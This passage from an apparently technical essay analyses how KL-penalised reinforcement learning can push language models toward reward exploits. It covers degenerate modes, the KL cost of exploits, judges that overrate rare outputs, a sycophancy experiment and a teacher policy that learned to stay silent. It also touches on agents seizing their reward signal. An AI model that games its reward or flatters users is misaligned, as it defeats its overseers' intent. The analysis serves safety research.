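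The model's most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Yet neither greedy decoding nor beam search with ten partial outputs returned any empty translations. For three other translation systems, the most probable translation was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of the sentences.

Yoshida and colleagues reduced the memory that this search needs and applied it to LLaMA-7B, a base model, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two fine-tuned versions of it. Across 1,000 assistant-style instructions, the single most probable response was empty for 70.7% with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. This difference is unsurprising because the fine-tuning data always contained full responses.

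The probability of an empty output is unusually easy to measure because only one sequence is empty. In one example from Yoshida and colleagues, a model translated a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The most probable output was the empty translation, with a log-probability of −7.91, or about one in 2,700. The most probable translation of exactly 12 tokens was fluent and had a log-probability of −9.60, or about one in 15,000. Ordinary sampling would return something other than these two more than 99.9% of the time. One selected headline can't establish a typical rate, but it shows how improbable even the most probable output can be. At one in 2,700, an empty output would still probably appear in a training run with many thousands of samples.

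Very short outputs, such as a one-word reply to a request for an essay, make up a larger class than the empty output. We can't infer the total probability of that class from the probability of the empty output.

### Copying the prompt

Some of the non-empty modes were also degenerate. LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the prompt and sometimes consisted of fragments of typesetting code. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt.

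The mode can be a complete copy of the prompt, for the same reason as with the ten bad abstracts described earlier. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a translation model that copies the source sentence only once in a billion attempts. If the sentence is long enough, the copy would still be more probable than any single good translation.

Once a model has copied the first few words of a sentence from its prompt, the rest of the sentence becomes more probable. Xu and colleagues put all the repeated sentences in the input, so their results should apply to text in a prompt as well as to text the model has just written.

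At least one result suggests that copied outputs, taken together, can be common. The pretrained reference model of Ziegler and colleagues opened 10.4% of its news summaries with the article's first three words. This is only a rough marker of copying, and summarizing encourages copying, but the rate is far higher than the rate of loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in ordinary samples.

### Boilerplate

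Evidence on stock phrases is thinner and mostly indirect. Holtzman and colleagues observe that the most probable long texts are often generic as well as repetitive. Welleck and colleagues recorded their model's most probable next token at each position in held-out human text. These predictions included about 11,600 different tokens, compared with 18,900 in the human text, and the model predicted common tokens too often. This would favour bland wording under greedy decoding, but it is weak evidence about sampled text because it covers only the model's top choices.

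Self-BLEU is a better indicator for whole outputs. It measures how much of each passage's wording also occurs in the other passages. Human texts scored 0.31, greedy text from GPT-2 Large scored 0.50, and ordinary samples from the same model scored 0.28. The samples shared slightly less wording with each other than the human texts did, so ordinary sampling from this base model did not produce stock phrases unusually often.

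That is roughly what pretraining should produce, because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. If 2% of documents of some kind end with the same polite phrase, a well-fitted model should end about 2% of the documents it generates of that kind the same way. Boilerplate can therefore have substantial class mass without any fault in the model. Like a loop, it also becomes much more probable once it starts, because the first few words of a fixed phrase largely determine the rest.

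Fine-tuning can also add stock outputs. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", presumably left over from its fine-tuning data. If such a placeholder earned a high proxy reward, it would be an exploit already probable under the fine-tuned reference, but it would have come from fine-tuning rather than from the base model.

### Rival explanations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues wrote in *MIXCE* (2023) that there was no agreement on what causes degeneration, and in 2026 Cardoso and colleagues still described it as having no single root cause. Researchers may disagree partly because they use "degeneration" for several kinds of output.

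Yoshida and colleagues attribute degenerate modes to low-entropy noise, meaning a small amount of bad training data that takes only a few forms. Their best evidence is that longer source sentences were more likely to have an empty mode, even though the translation model gave the empty output a lower probability as the source grew longer. The most natural reading is that good translations became so numerous that the probability of each fell even faster. The LLaMA-7B prompts with non-empty modes also fit this explanation, because most of them asked for a fact with a single answer. They also cite an earlier result by Ott and colleagues, who found that translation models had more trouble with degenerate search results after training on examples in which the "translation" was a copy of the source.

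Stahlberg and Byrne instead see an inherent bias towards short outputs, which they consider a serious model error. They required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, which excluded the empty one, but the search still tended to return translations that were much too short. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the exact length, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent, provided the length allowed a complete sentence. Their search was practical only up to 12 tokens. The two results are compatible because a minimum length still lets short outputs compete against longer ones, whose probabilities are products of more terms, while an exact length removes that competition.

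Noise could give even a perfect model a bad mode, but in real models, error may also contribute. Stahlberg and Byrne found that a larger and better translation system had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of their main model. If the two systems learned from similar data, noise alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Welleck and colleagues attribute repetition to the training objective. Standard training raises the probability of each correct next token, given the human-written text before it. This objective depends little on which token ranks first, and it never corrects the model's own continuations. Welleck's team added a term that lowers the probability of repeated tokens, and fewer than 1,500 updates with a version that penalised repeated sequences greatly reduced repetition. Xu and colleagues also reduced repetition by training a model on artificially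 repeated sentences so that each further repetition became less probable. But a direct penalty on repetition would probably reduce it whatever the original cause, so these results are weak evidence that the objective causes repetition.

Zhang and colleagues criticize the objective for a different reason, which is that it strongly penalizes a model for giving human text too little probability, but only weakly for giving some probability to text that no human would write. This helps to explain why ordinary samples can be incoherent, and why pretrained GPT-2 on average gives human text a higher probability than it gives its own samples. It does less to explain loops, which have very high probability under the model.

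Li, Lan and colleagues trace loops to repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by repetitiveness, split each dataset into six parts with equal word counts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding, often with more than ten times the repetition in the training data. In another experiment, they kept the training text the same but randomly blocked the model from attending to repeated words, which gave it less opportunity to learn to copy them, and repetition fell substantially. This experiment is stronger evidence than their fine-tuning of Llama2-7B, because Wikipedia text differs from instruction data in many ways besides its repetitiveness.

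Repetition in the data cannot fully explain loops, because something must amplify it. The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured could do so. A model learns from useful repetition that whatever has appeared before is likely to appear again. Greedy decoding then follows this pattern without the occasional unexpected words that interrupt it in human text. On present evidence, this combination seems to be the best explanation for loops, and low-entropy noise the best explanation for empty and copied modes.

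### Probable sequences and common outputs

None of these explanations requires degenerate outputs to be common in samples. At a perplexity of 1.50, even a 200-token greedy passage has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁵, so it would take about 10³² equally probable looping passages to make up 0.1% of samples. Direct counts from ordinary sampling are therefore much better evidence of the total probability of degenerate text than the very low perplexities are.

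Those counts depend on the sampling method. A training run that uses a low temperature or discards improbable tokens may produce many more loops than sampling from the unmodified distribution would. Longer answers are also more likely to loop. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of entering a permanent loop in each stretch of 200 tokens will do so in about 1.2% of 24,000-token answers. Almost all the counts for loops and stock wording come from GPT-2 Large, a small base model by current standards, on web text, so they may not apply to a particular reference policy and its training prompts.

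## What it costs in KL to move onto an exploit

The KL divergence a policy needs to adopt an exploit depends on the logarithm of the exploit's class mass. Using an exploit all the time requires only 11.5 more nats if it is 100,000 times rarer under the reference policy. Below, we use this relationship to predict the tilted optimum and to bound what a fixed KL budget allows. We treat one prompt at a time unless stated otherwise, so π0(H) is short for π0(H|x).

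### The cost of always using the exploit

Suppose a policy produces only outputs in the exploit class H, and chooses among them in the same proportions as the reference. Each of those outputs is then 1/π0(H) times as probable as it was under the reference. The ratio is the same for every output, so the KL divergence is simply its logarithm:

KL = −ln π0(H).

That is 3.9 nats for a class mass of 2%, 9.2 nats for one in 10,000 and 20.7 nats for one in a billion.

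No policy that stays entirely inside H can do it for less. If q is such a policy, and π0(·|H) is the reference conditioned on H, then

KL(q ‖ π0) = −ln π0(H) + KL(q ‖ π0(·|H)),

and the last term is never negative. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result for answers that pass an automatic test, but the proof works for any class. The extra term can be large. If H consists of a million equally probable variants of a stock reply, a policy that always uses the same variant pays 13.8 nats more than one that uses them all.

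A partial move is much cheaper. The lowest cost of using the exploit with probability p is

p ln(p/π0(H)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π0(H))).

For an exploit with a class mass of one in 10,000, this comes to 0.04 nats for a rate of 1%, 0.6 nats for 10% and 3.9 nats for 50%. The exploit can therefore become a hundred times as common with little increase in KL divergence.

### Where the tilted optimum ends up

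The formula for the tilted optimum has a short proof. Substituting the definition of π* into the training objective gives, for any policy q,

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from one general identity. He also traces the result to control theory work from 2005 and 2007, and writes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

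Adding up the probabilities of the outputs in H, and of those outside it, gives the odds of the exploit at the optimum. Z cancels:

π*(H)/π*(not H) = [π0(H)/π0(not H)] × [mean of exp(r/β) inside H / mean of exp(r/β) outside H].

Both means are over outputs of the reference policy. *GARDO*'s rule for the odds between two outputs is the special case where each class contains only one output.

If every exploit scores exactly 1 more than every other output, the second bracket is exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this is about 22,000, which raises a class mass of 10⁻⁴ to about 69% but leaves one of 10⁻⁹ near 0.002%. Halving β squares the factor to about 485 million, which raises the 10⁻⁹ class to about 33%.

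| Class mass under the reference | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β at which the exploit reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.26 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.11 |
| 10⁻⁹ | below 0.001% | 0.002% | 33% | over 99.9% | 0.048 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 98% | 0.022 |

An exploit goes from negligible to dominant over a fairly narrow range of β. It reaches 50% probability at the midpoint of that range, where β equals the reward gap divided by the log odds against the exploit under the reference. An exploit with a gap of 0.5 would therefore reach 50% at half the β values in the last column.

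The same β can thus be a strong penalty for one exploit and almost no penalty for another. Dymetman makes this point about correct answers. For 90% of outputs to pass a test, designers need β = 0.23 when the starting model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 when it passes half the time. If the starting model already passes 90% of the time, they need no reward. He suggests choosing the target pass rate and calculating β from it. Designers can't do this for an exploit they haven't noticed, because they don't know its class mass.

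### What a fixed KL budget rules out

Some training runs aim for a certain KL divergence instead of fixing β, as Ziegler and colleagues did for two of their tasks. Suppose the divergence may not exceed K. To find the highest possible probability of the exploit, we can ignore everything about an output except whether it belongs to H. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality), so if the policy uses the exploit with probability p,

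p ln(p/π0(H)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π0(H))) ≤ K.

The terms p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) are never below −ln 2, which they reach at p = 0.5. The remaining part of the second term, −(1 − p) ln(1 − π0(H)), is never negative. Replacing the former by −ln 2, dropping the latter and rearranging leaves

p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/π0(H)).

This is the simplest case of a result in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017). Statisticians mostly use such inequalities to prove an upper bound on how often any method can identify the right hypothesis from limited data.

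With K = 10, the formula gives 116% for a class mass of 10⁻⁴, so it sets no limit. This is correct, because using such an exploit all the time requires a KL of only 9.2 nats, which is less than K. The limit is about 52% for a mass of 10⁻⁹ and about 23% for 10⁻²⁰. Solving the original inequality numerically gives almost the same figures, so the simplification loosens the limit only slightly.

The limit falls so slowly as class mass shrinks that a budget of 10 nats can hardly ever guarantee a low exploit rate. For the formula to guarantee a rate below 1%, the exploit's class mass would have to be under about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴. A single long text can easily be that improbable, but a whole class of outputs that share a flaw will seldom be.

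A KL limit of 10 nats allows a policy to use the 10⁻⁹ exploit up to about 52% of the time, and the highest-scoring policy reaches that rate if the exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Under a fixed KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would use it only about 0.002% of the time. The rates differ because the penalty applies to every nat, while the limit has no effect below 10 nats.

KL budgets are also usually averages over prompts. With an average of 1 nat, a policy could diverge by 9.2 nats on 11% of the prompts and leave its behaviour on the rest unchanged. A divergence of 9.2 nats is enough to always use an exploit whose original probability was 10⁻⁴. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a version of the inequality for averages, which here limits the exploit's overall rate to 18% but places no useful limit on its rate for any one prompt.

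### One-time costs and costs per token

Because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, the KL divergence over a whole output is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and describes a policy that learned to output nothing within a small KL budget. Intuitively, the paper explains, the total is the amount of evidence an observer could expect to collect that the outputs came from the trained policy and not from the reference.

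Suppose two policies each always write one fixed 200-token text. The first writes a loop, which adds 15 nats of KL to start and 0.01 nats per token after that, or about 17 nats in total. The second writes an ordinary passage, which adds 1.5 nats per token, or 300 nats in total. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they follow the pattern we would expect from the experiments on repetition. At β = 0.1, always writing the loop would beat leaving the reference unchanged only if the loop scored over 1.7 more than the reference's usual outputs. The ordinary passage would have to score over 30 more. Doubling the length adds 2 nats to the loop's KL and 300 to the passage's.

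It does not follow that the KL penalty favours loops over ordinary writing. What makes the second policy expensive is that it always writes the same passage. The KL divergence can be split into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π0) = (average of −ln π0(y) over the policy's outputs) − (entropy of the policy).

A policy that always writes one text has zero entropy, so its KL divergence from the reference is the full 17 or 300 nats. If a policy instead samples ordinary text exactly as the reference does, each text may also have a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, but the policy's entropy is then 300 nats and the divergence is zero. Training under the KL penalty therefore favors a loop only if the loop earns more reward.

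Variety reduces the KL needed to produce loops in the same way. If each of 22,000 different loops requires 17 nats on its own, a policy that picks among them at random requires only about 7. This is again −ln π0(H), since the loops together have a probability of about e⁻⁷.

Averaging KL divergence per token can hide a large increase at a single point, just as perplexity can. If a policy always gives a stock reply that the reference model gave once in 10,000 attempts, the opening adds about 9.2 nats and the remaining tokens add almost nothing, because they are nearly certain once the reply has begun. Over a 1,000-token answer, the average is only 0.009 nats per token, which slight changes in word choice throughout the answer could also produce. The average also shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if the behaviour at the start is the same.

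The distinction between per-token and total KL can affect the training objective as well as the log. If a program divides the penalty by the answer's length but not the reward, then β = 0.1 on a 200-token answer is equivalent to β = 0.0005 on the total KL. A reward gap of 1 would then tilt the odds by a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰, enough to overcome almost any rarity under the base model. Dividing both the reward and the penalty by the length leaves their balance unchanged for an answer of that length.

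Measurements of trained models suggest that large changes at a few tokens are common. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The team compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position in the trained models' answers to AIME 2024 problems. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, which uses no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the other version. The average difference was greatest near the beginning of an answer. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with tokens sampled from the trained model, as the base model wrote its answers, was enough to recover the trained model's gains in accuracy.

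*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports a similar pattern for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The KL divergence between the trained model and its reference model was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

Neither result is about exploits. *Sparse but Critical* also measures the differences in Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 0.69 nats at a token. If a token goes from a probability of one in a million to near certainty, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. We therefore can't add up the published differences to get the total KL divergence from training. They do make it likely that a per-token average poorly describes how a policy has changed.

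### A judge that overrates rare outputs

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show why checking the judge against human labels before training can miss such exploits. The reference policy produces a single good output, which stands in for all good outputs, with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise produces one of m equally probable bad outputs. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives every bad output a score of γ > 0.

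Suppose ε is 0.1%, there are 100 bad outputs, and γ is 0.5. The judge is wrong by 1.5 on each bad output, but its average error on the reference's samples is only 0.0015. It would look extremely accurate to a team that labelled 1,000 such samples, because they would find one bad output on average and have a 37% chance of finding none.

The tilted optimum multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β). At β = 0.05 this factor is about 22,000, which raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to about 96%. At β = 0.1 the factor is 148 and the share rises to 13%. An average over the reference's samples gives the bad outputs a weight of one in a thousand, but the tilt gives extra weight to the outputs the judge scores highest, which in this model are exactly the ones it gets wrong.

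Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that a label corrects the judge's score only for the output that received it, so labels help little in this example. Ten thousand ordinary samples would include about ten bad outputs. Labeling them all would correct those ten but leave the other 90 overrated, and at β = 0.05 the optimum would still produce bad outputs about 95% of the time. Even if only one bad output remained uncorrected, the optimum would produce it about 18% of the time.

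Finding all the bad outputs is a version of the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. Ordinary sampling takes roughly (m/ε) ln m draws, or about 460,000 in this example. If the team could sample mostly bad outputs, it would need only about m ln m draws, or 460. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no method of drawing samples independently does much better than this, and their proposed method, envelope sampling, comes close.

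The assumption about labels is pessimistic. If all 100 bad outputs share an obvious flaw, such as an invented citation, one labelled example might be enough to correct the judge's instructions for all of them. The team would need only about 1/ε samples, or 1,000, for a reasonable chance of finding one. That is still a lot of expert labels, but very few samples by the standards of reinforcement learning. A training run that begins by drawing 100,000 outputs will produce about 100 bad ones, each with an unusually high score, so training can easily find an exploit that is too rare to appear in the labels.

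An experiment on flattery has the same structure. Dandapanthula and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B 58 trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer. The model answers as an assistant, so it is presumably not a base model in the strict sense. They allowed only the correct answer and the user's answer, which let them calculate the tilt exactly. The model agreed with the user's error 3.1% of the time. A judge instructed to reward agreement raised this to 37.7% at the optimum with β = 0.25, a much stronger penalty than in the examples above. After the team corrected the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took more than 14,000 draws from the model.

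The team calculated the optimum instead of training the model, so this experiment confirms the arithmetic with realistic probabilities and scores but doesn't show whether a real training run would reach that optimum. The judge's instructions also guaranteed that it would reward the wrong behaviour, so the 37.7% can't be used to estimate how often ordinary judges cause this problem.

### Assumptions behind the forecasts

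The calculations of the KL needed to reach an exploit and of the limit set by a KL budget hold for any policy. The forecasts of how common an exploit becomes assume that rewards are roughly constant within the exploit class and roughly constant outside it, that training reaches the optimum, and that it finds the exploit at all.

When rewards within an exploit class are unequal, an estimate based on the average score can be far too low, because the mean of exp(r/β) depends mostly on the highest scores. Suppose 1% of the outputs in H earn an extra point and the rest score the same as ordinary outputs. The average advantage of the class is then 0.01, which would suggest a factor of about 1.1 at β = 0.1. The true factor is about 221, nearly all of it from the 1%.

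High scores outside H have the opposite effect. If 1% of ordinary outputs are excellent honest answers that also earn the extra point, an exploit with a mass of 10⁻⁴ reaches only about 1% at β = 0.1, instead of the 69% it would reach without them. The optimal policy puts most of its probability on the honest answers, because they score as well as the exploit and the reference produces them about a hundred times as often. How much an exploit gains therefore depends on how often the reference earns the same reward honestly, which may be almost never on hard prompts.

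Dymetman says training may miss the optimum because the search gets stuck or because the network can't represent the optimum. He illustrates the second reason with sequences of three tokens that earn a reward when the last token matches the first. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't take the first into account. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of them. The reference conditioned on success would give about half its probability to the six successful sequences that use more than one token, which the trained policy rarely produces.

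This example contains no reward hacking, because all its successful sequences are equally good. But it suggests that training may favour rewarded outputs that are easy to represent. A stock phrase that works on every prompt is easier to represent than a different correct answer for each. Real training might therefore put more probability on such an exploit than the tilted optimum does, though this is a conjecture from a tiny model.

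For rare exploits, the most doubtful assumption is that training explores enough to find them. At β = 0.05, the tilted optimum assigns a 33% probability to an exploit that has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the reference model, but a million samples from the reference model would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

Best-of-n can only choose among the n outputs it has drawn. If an exploit with probability 10⁻⁴ outscores everything else, best-of-n selects it about 1% of the time with n = 100 and 63% of the time with n = 10,000. For the 10⁻⁹ exploit, n would have to be around a billion to reach the same 63%. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper bound of ln n − 1 + 1/n on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, which is 8.2 nats for n = 10,000.

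KL divergence is a poor measure of how hard an exploit is to find. In the examples with a reward gap of 1, the optimum for the 10⁻⁴ exploit at β = 0.1 is 5.7 nats from the reference, and the optimum for the 10⁻⁹ exploit at β = 0.05 is 6.1 nats away. Aminian and colleagues instead use coverage, the average of how many times more probable each of the optimum's outputs is than it was under the reference. High coverage means that the reference seldom produces the outputs that are common under the optimum. It is about 4,700 for the 10⁻⁴ exploit and 107 million for the 10⁻⁹ one. Coverage minus one is the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to KL as a penalty. A χ² penalty would separate these two optima far more than a KL penalty does.

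## A policy with a small KL budget that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues argue that where a base model is uncertain, a policy can stay close to it and still do things that people never do. This matters because a base model seems like a good reference policy, given that it imitates the people who wrote its training text. They support the claim with a theorem about an idealized imitator and an experiment in which a policy playing a teacher learned to say nothing within a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

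### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Pretraining makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and a KL penalty keeps KL(trained policy ‖ imitator) small. Designers who trust the people in the data also want KL(trained policy ‖ people) to be small. Keeping the first two small does not guarantee this, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances by which two towns that are each within five miles of a third are at most ten miles apart.

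Cohen and colleagues prove the point with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of people from the imitator is 0.01 nats. A trained policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes does what they never do. The gap can be large even when both divergences are finite. If people took the action once in a trillion times and the imitator still took it 1% of the time, a policy that always took it would be 4.6 nats from the imitator and 27.6 nats from people.

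Imitators can easily make this kind of error because pretraining penalizes it only weakly. Giving 1% probability to something people never do lowers the probability of each thing they do by only 1%.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The main argument has four premises:

- In a situation unlike its training data, an imitator must give some probability to behaviour that people would never show, because it has too little evidence to exclude it.
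- It is least able to exclude simple behaviour.
- Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple.
- Reinforcement learning can find behaviour that the imitator has not excluded, and make it common.

If all four hold, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues regard this as dangerous in itself, because the proxy reward is imperfect and a very capable agent might maximize it by taking control of the reward signal.

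They define "simple" using Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every computer program that might have produced the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The method multiplies each weight by the probability the program gave to the data so far, then predicts with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Behaviour is simple if a short program produces it. Even a brilliant plan can be simple, because a short program can search through all policies for one that gets more than a given amount of reward. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but running time doesn't affect a program's starting weight.

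### The theorem and the amount of training data

By Theorem 1, once some event has happened for the first time, there is always a policy that earns reward as close to the maximum as desired while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the reward target, and it includes a constant for the search program.

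The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until the event occurs, and then predicts that people will follow the near-optimal policy. If the modification takes Δ extra bits, each copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. When the event occurs, the copies together therefore have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the near-optimal policy. So

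KL(near-optimal policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ ln 2,

or about 0.69 nats per bit, which is what it costs to move onto a class with a mass of 2^(−Δ). (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. In nats this gives a looser limit, which is still valid.)

More training data doesn't tighten the constraint, because each program and its copy have made identical predictions about all of it. A million examples of people behaving well are equally consistent with people always behaving well and with people behaving well until the event, then maximizing reward. More data can only reduce the number of events that are still unprecedented.

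However, simple events run out extremely slowly. For example, reaching a time step that is an enormous round number is a simple event, because the number has a short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy could imitate people until such an event occurs and still have its whole KL budget left.

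The bound depends somewhat on the data. The number that sets the reward target is the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history, and this number can be harder to describe when the history is longer. The effect is small if half the maximum reward is enough, because a power of two is then precise enough. For a history with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, writing down the exponent takes about 30 bits.

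The limit is large by the standards of language-model training. A modification of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, gives a limit of 693 nats, so the theorem doesn't imply that a 10-nat budget on a single answer will fail. Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the total divergence over an agent's lifetime, which would reach 693 nats after 693 answers at 1 nat each.

They still consider KL divergence better than some alternatives, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If that distance is capped at 1%, the best policy moves 1% of its probability to the most rewarding actions, however improbable they were, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the people. Under a KL limit, anything with zero probability under the reference stays impossible.

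### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, as the reference policy. The trained policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

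The team first tried a constant KL penalty per token but could not find a workable weight. A small penalty had too little effect once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to restrain the policy at that point stopped it from learning at all. This fits the narrow range of β over which the tilted optimum goes from almost no exploitation to almost entirely exploitation. They switched to a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and its output layer mixed the new probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount. The budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training.

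With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student gave empty replies. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, a mediocre score, but silent exchanges are short, so many more of them fit into an episode. If an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and a silent one takes ten, the teacher can collect at most about five points in 256 tokens from ordinary exchanges, but more than twelve from silent ones. The flaw was therefore more in adding up the sentiment scores under a token limit than in the scores themselves.

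Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After that, further silence added very little because Mixtral gave a high probability to another empty line. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and also added divergence essentially only once. The 10-nat policy kept the double spacing and used almost its whole budget to make silence more likely, but could not guarantee it.

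GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. Each row of the table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the policy named first, with 95% confidence intervals of about two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat policy against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
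| 20-nat policy against the 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but preferring a conversation to a page of blank turns takes little judgement.

The team also doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the lower average might be expected to make the teacher behave more like the base model. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same per-token average as 10 nats over 256, but it produced more empty replies because one switch at the start affects everything that follows.

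### Improbable before training, but cheap to reach

Mixtral gives every finite output some probability, so silence was in its strict support. It is harder to tell whether silence was also in the effective support. If the 20-nat policy fell silent in essentially every episode, the base model must have given lasting silence a probability of at least e⁻²⁰, or one in 485 million, though the true figure could be much higher. Training took six million time steps, perhaps 23,000 episodes. If the probability was at that lower limit, 23,000 episodes sampled from the base model would have only about a one-in-20,000 chance of including lasting silence.

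But training did not need to sample the whole pattern. A single empty reply is much more probable than an entire silent episode, and for many prompts it is a base model's most probable output. The teacher also received a reward after every exchange. If Mixtral left one teacher line in 10,000 empty, a run with over 100,000 such lines would contain about ten empty ones. Training could then reach longer silences in small steps, as it can with a reward model that favours emphatic answers. So a single empty reply was probably in the base model's effective support, even if lasting silence was not.

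### How well the premises hold

The experiment best supports the premise that reinforcement learning can amplify behavior the imitator has not ruled out. It gives weaker evidence that training amplified an error in the imitator. After a dozen blank turns in a transcript, another blank turn is a good prediction of what a human writer would produce, so the divergence late in the episode could be low even if Mixtral's predictions were accurate. If Mixtral did overestimate the probability of silence, it did so for the first few blank turns.

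Cohen and colleagues do argue that it made such a mistake. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, a policy within 10 nats of the base model can be more than 10 nats from the people it imitates. But this is a guess about the data, and web text may well contain blank templates and damaged transcripts. The 22,000 figure also assumes that the policy is almost always silent, while the 10-nat policies had only moderate success. If they were silent in this way in half of their episodes, people would have to do the same in fewer than about one in two billion conversations to guarantee a divergence above 10 nats.

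The premise that imitators are least able to rule out simple behaviour is true by construction for Solomonoff induction. For neural networks, Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate the same preference for short programs. The silent teacher is consistent with this, as are the loops described earlier, which became more probable even when the repeated text was random. But the experiment didn't include the unprecedented event that the theorem requires, unless the first few blank turns count as one.

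Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence was simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but its optimality did not make it simple. If empty replies had earned nothing, the best teacher might have needed to write varied and cheerful conversation. The theorem also treats a short program as simple even if it needs an astronomically long search. A neural network with limited computation per token may be unable to represent such a policy, though it can easily represent one that outputs a blank line.

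In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter (2025), reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction, including a related one named the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. They point out that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and that a person who took control of the world and let humanity die out would be extremely unusual. The two positions are compatible because an imitator may give a dangerous plan so little probability that it never acts on it, while a policy trained for reward could still make that plan common.

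The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The team discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying how a well-optimized policy behaves, but it means we can't use the remaining runs to judge how reliably training finds the exploit. The results show that a bad, simple pattern can lie within 20 nats of a real base model, but they don't show that the theorem explains why.

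### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

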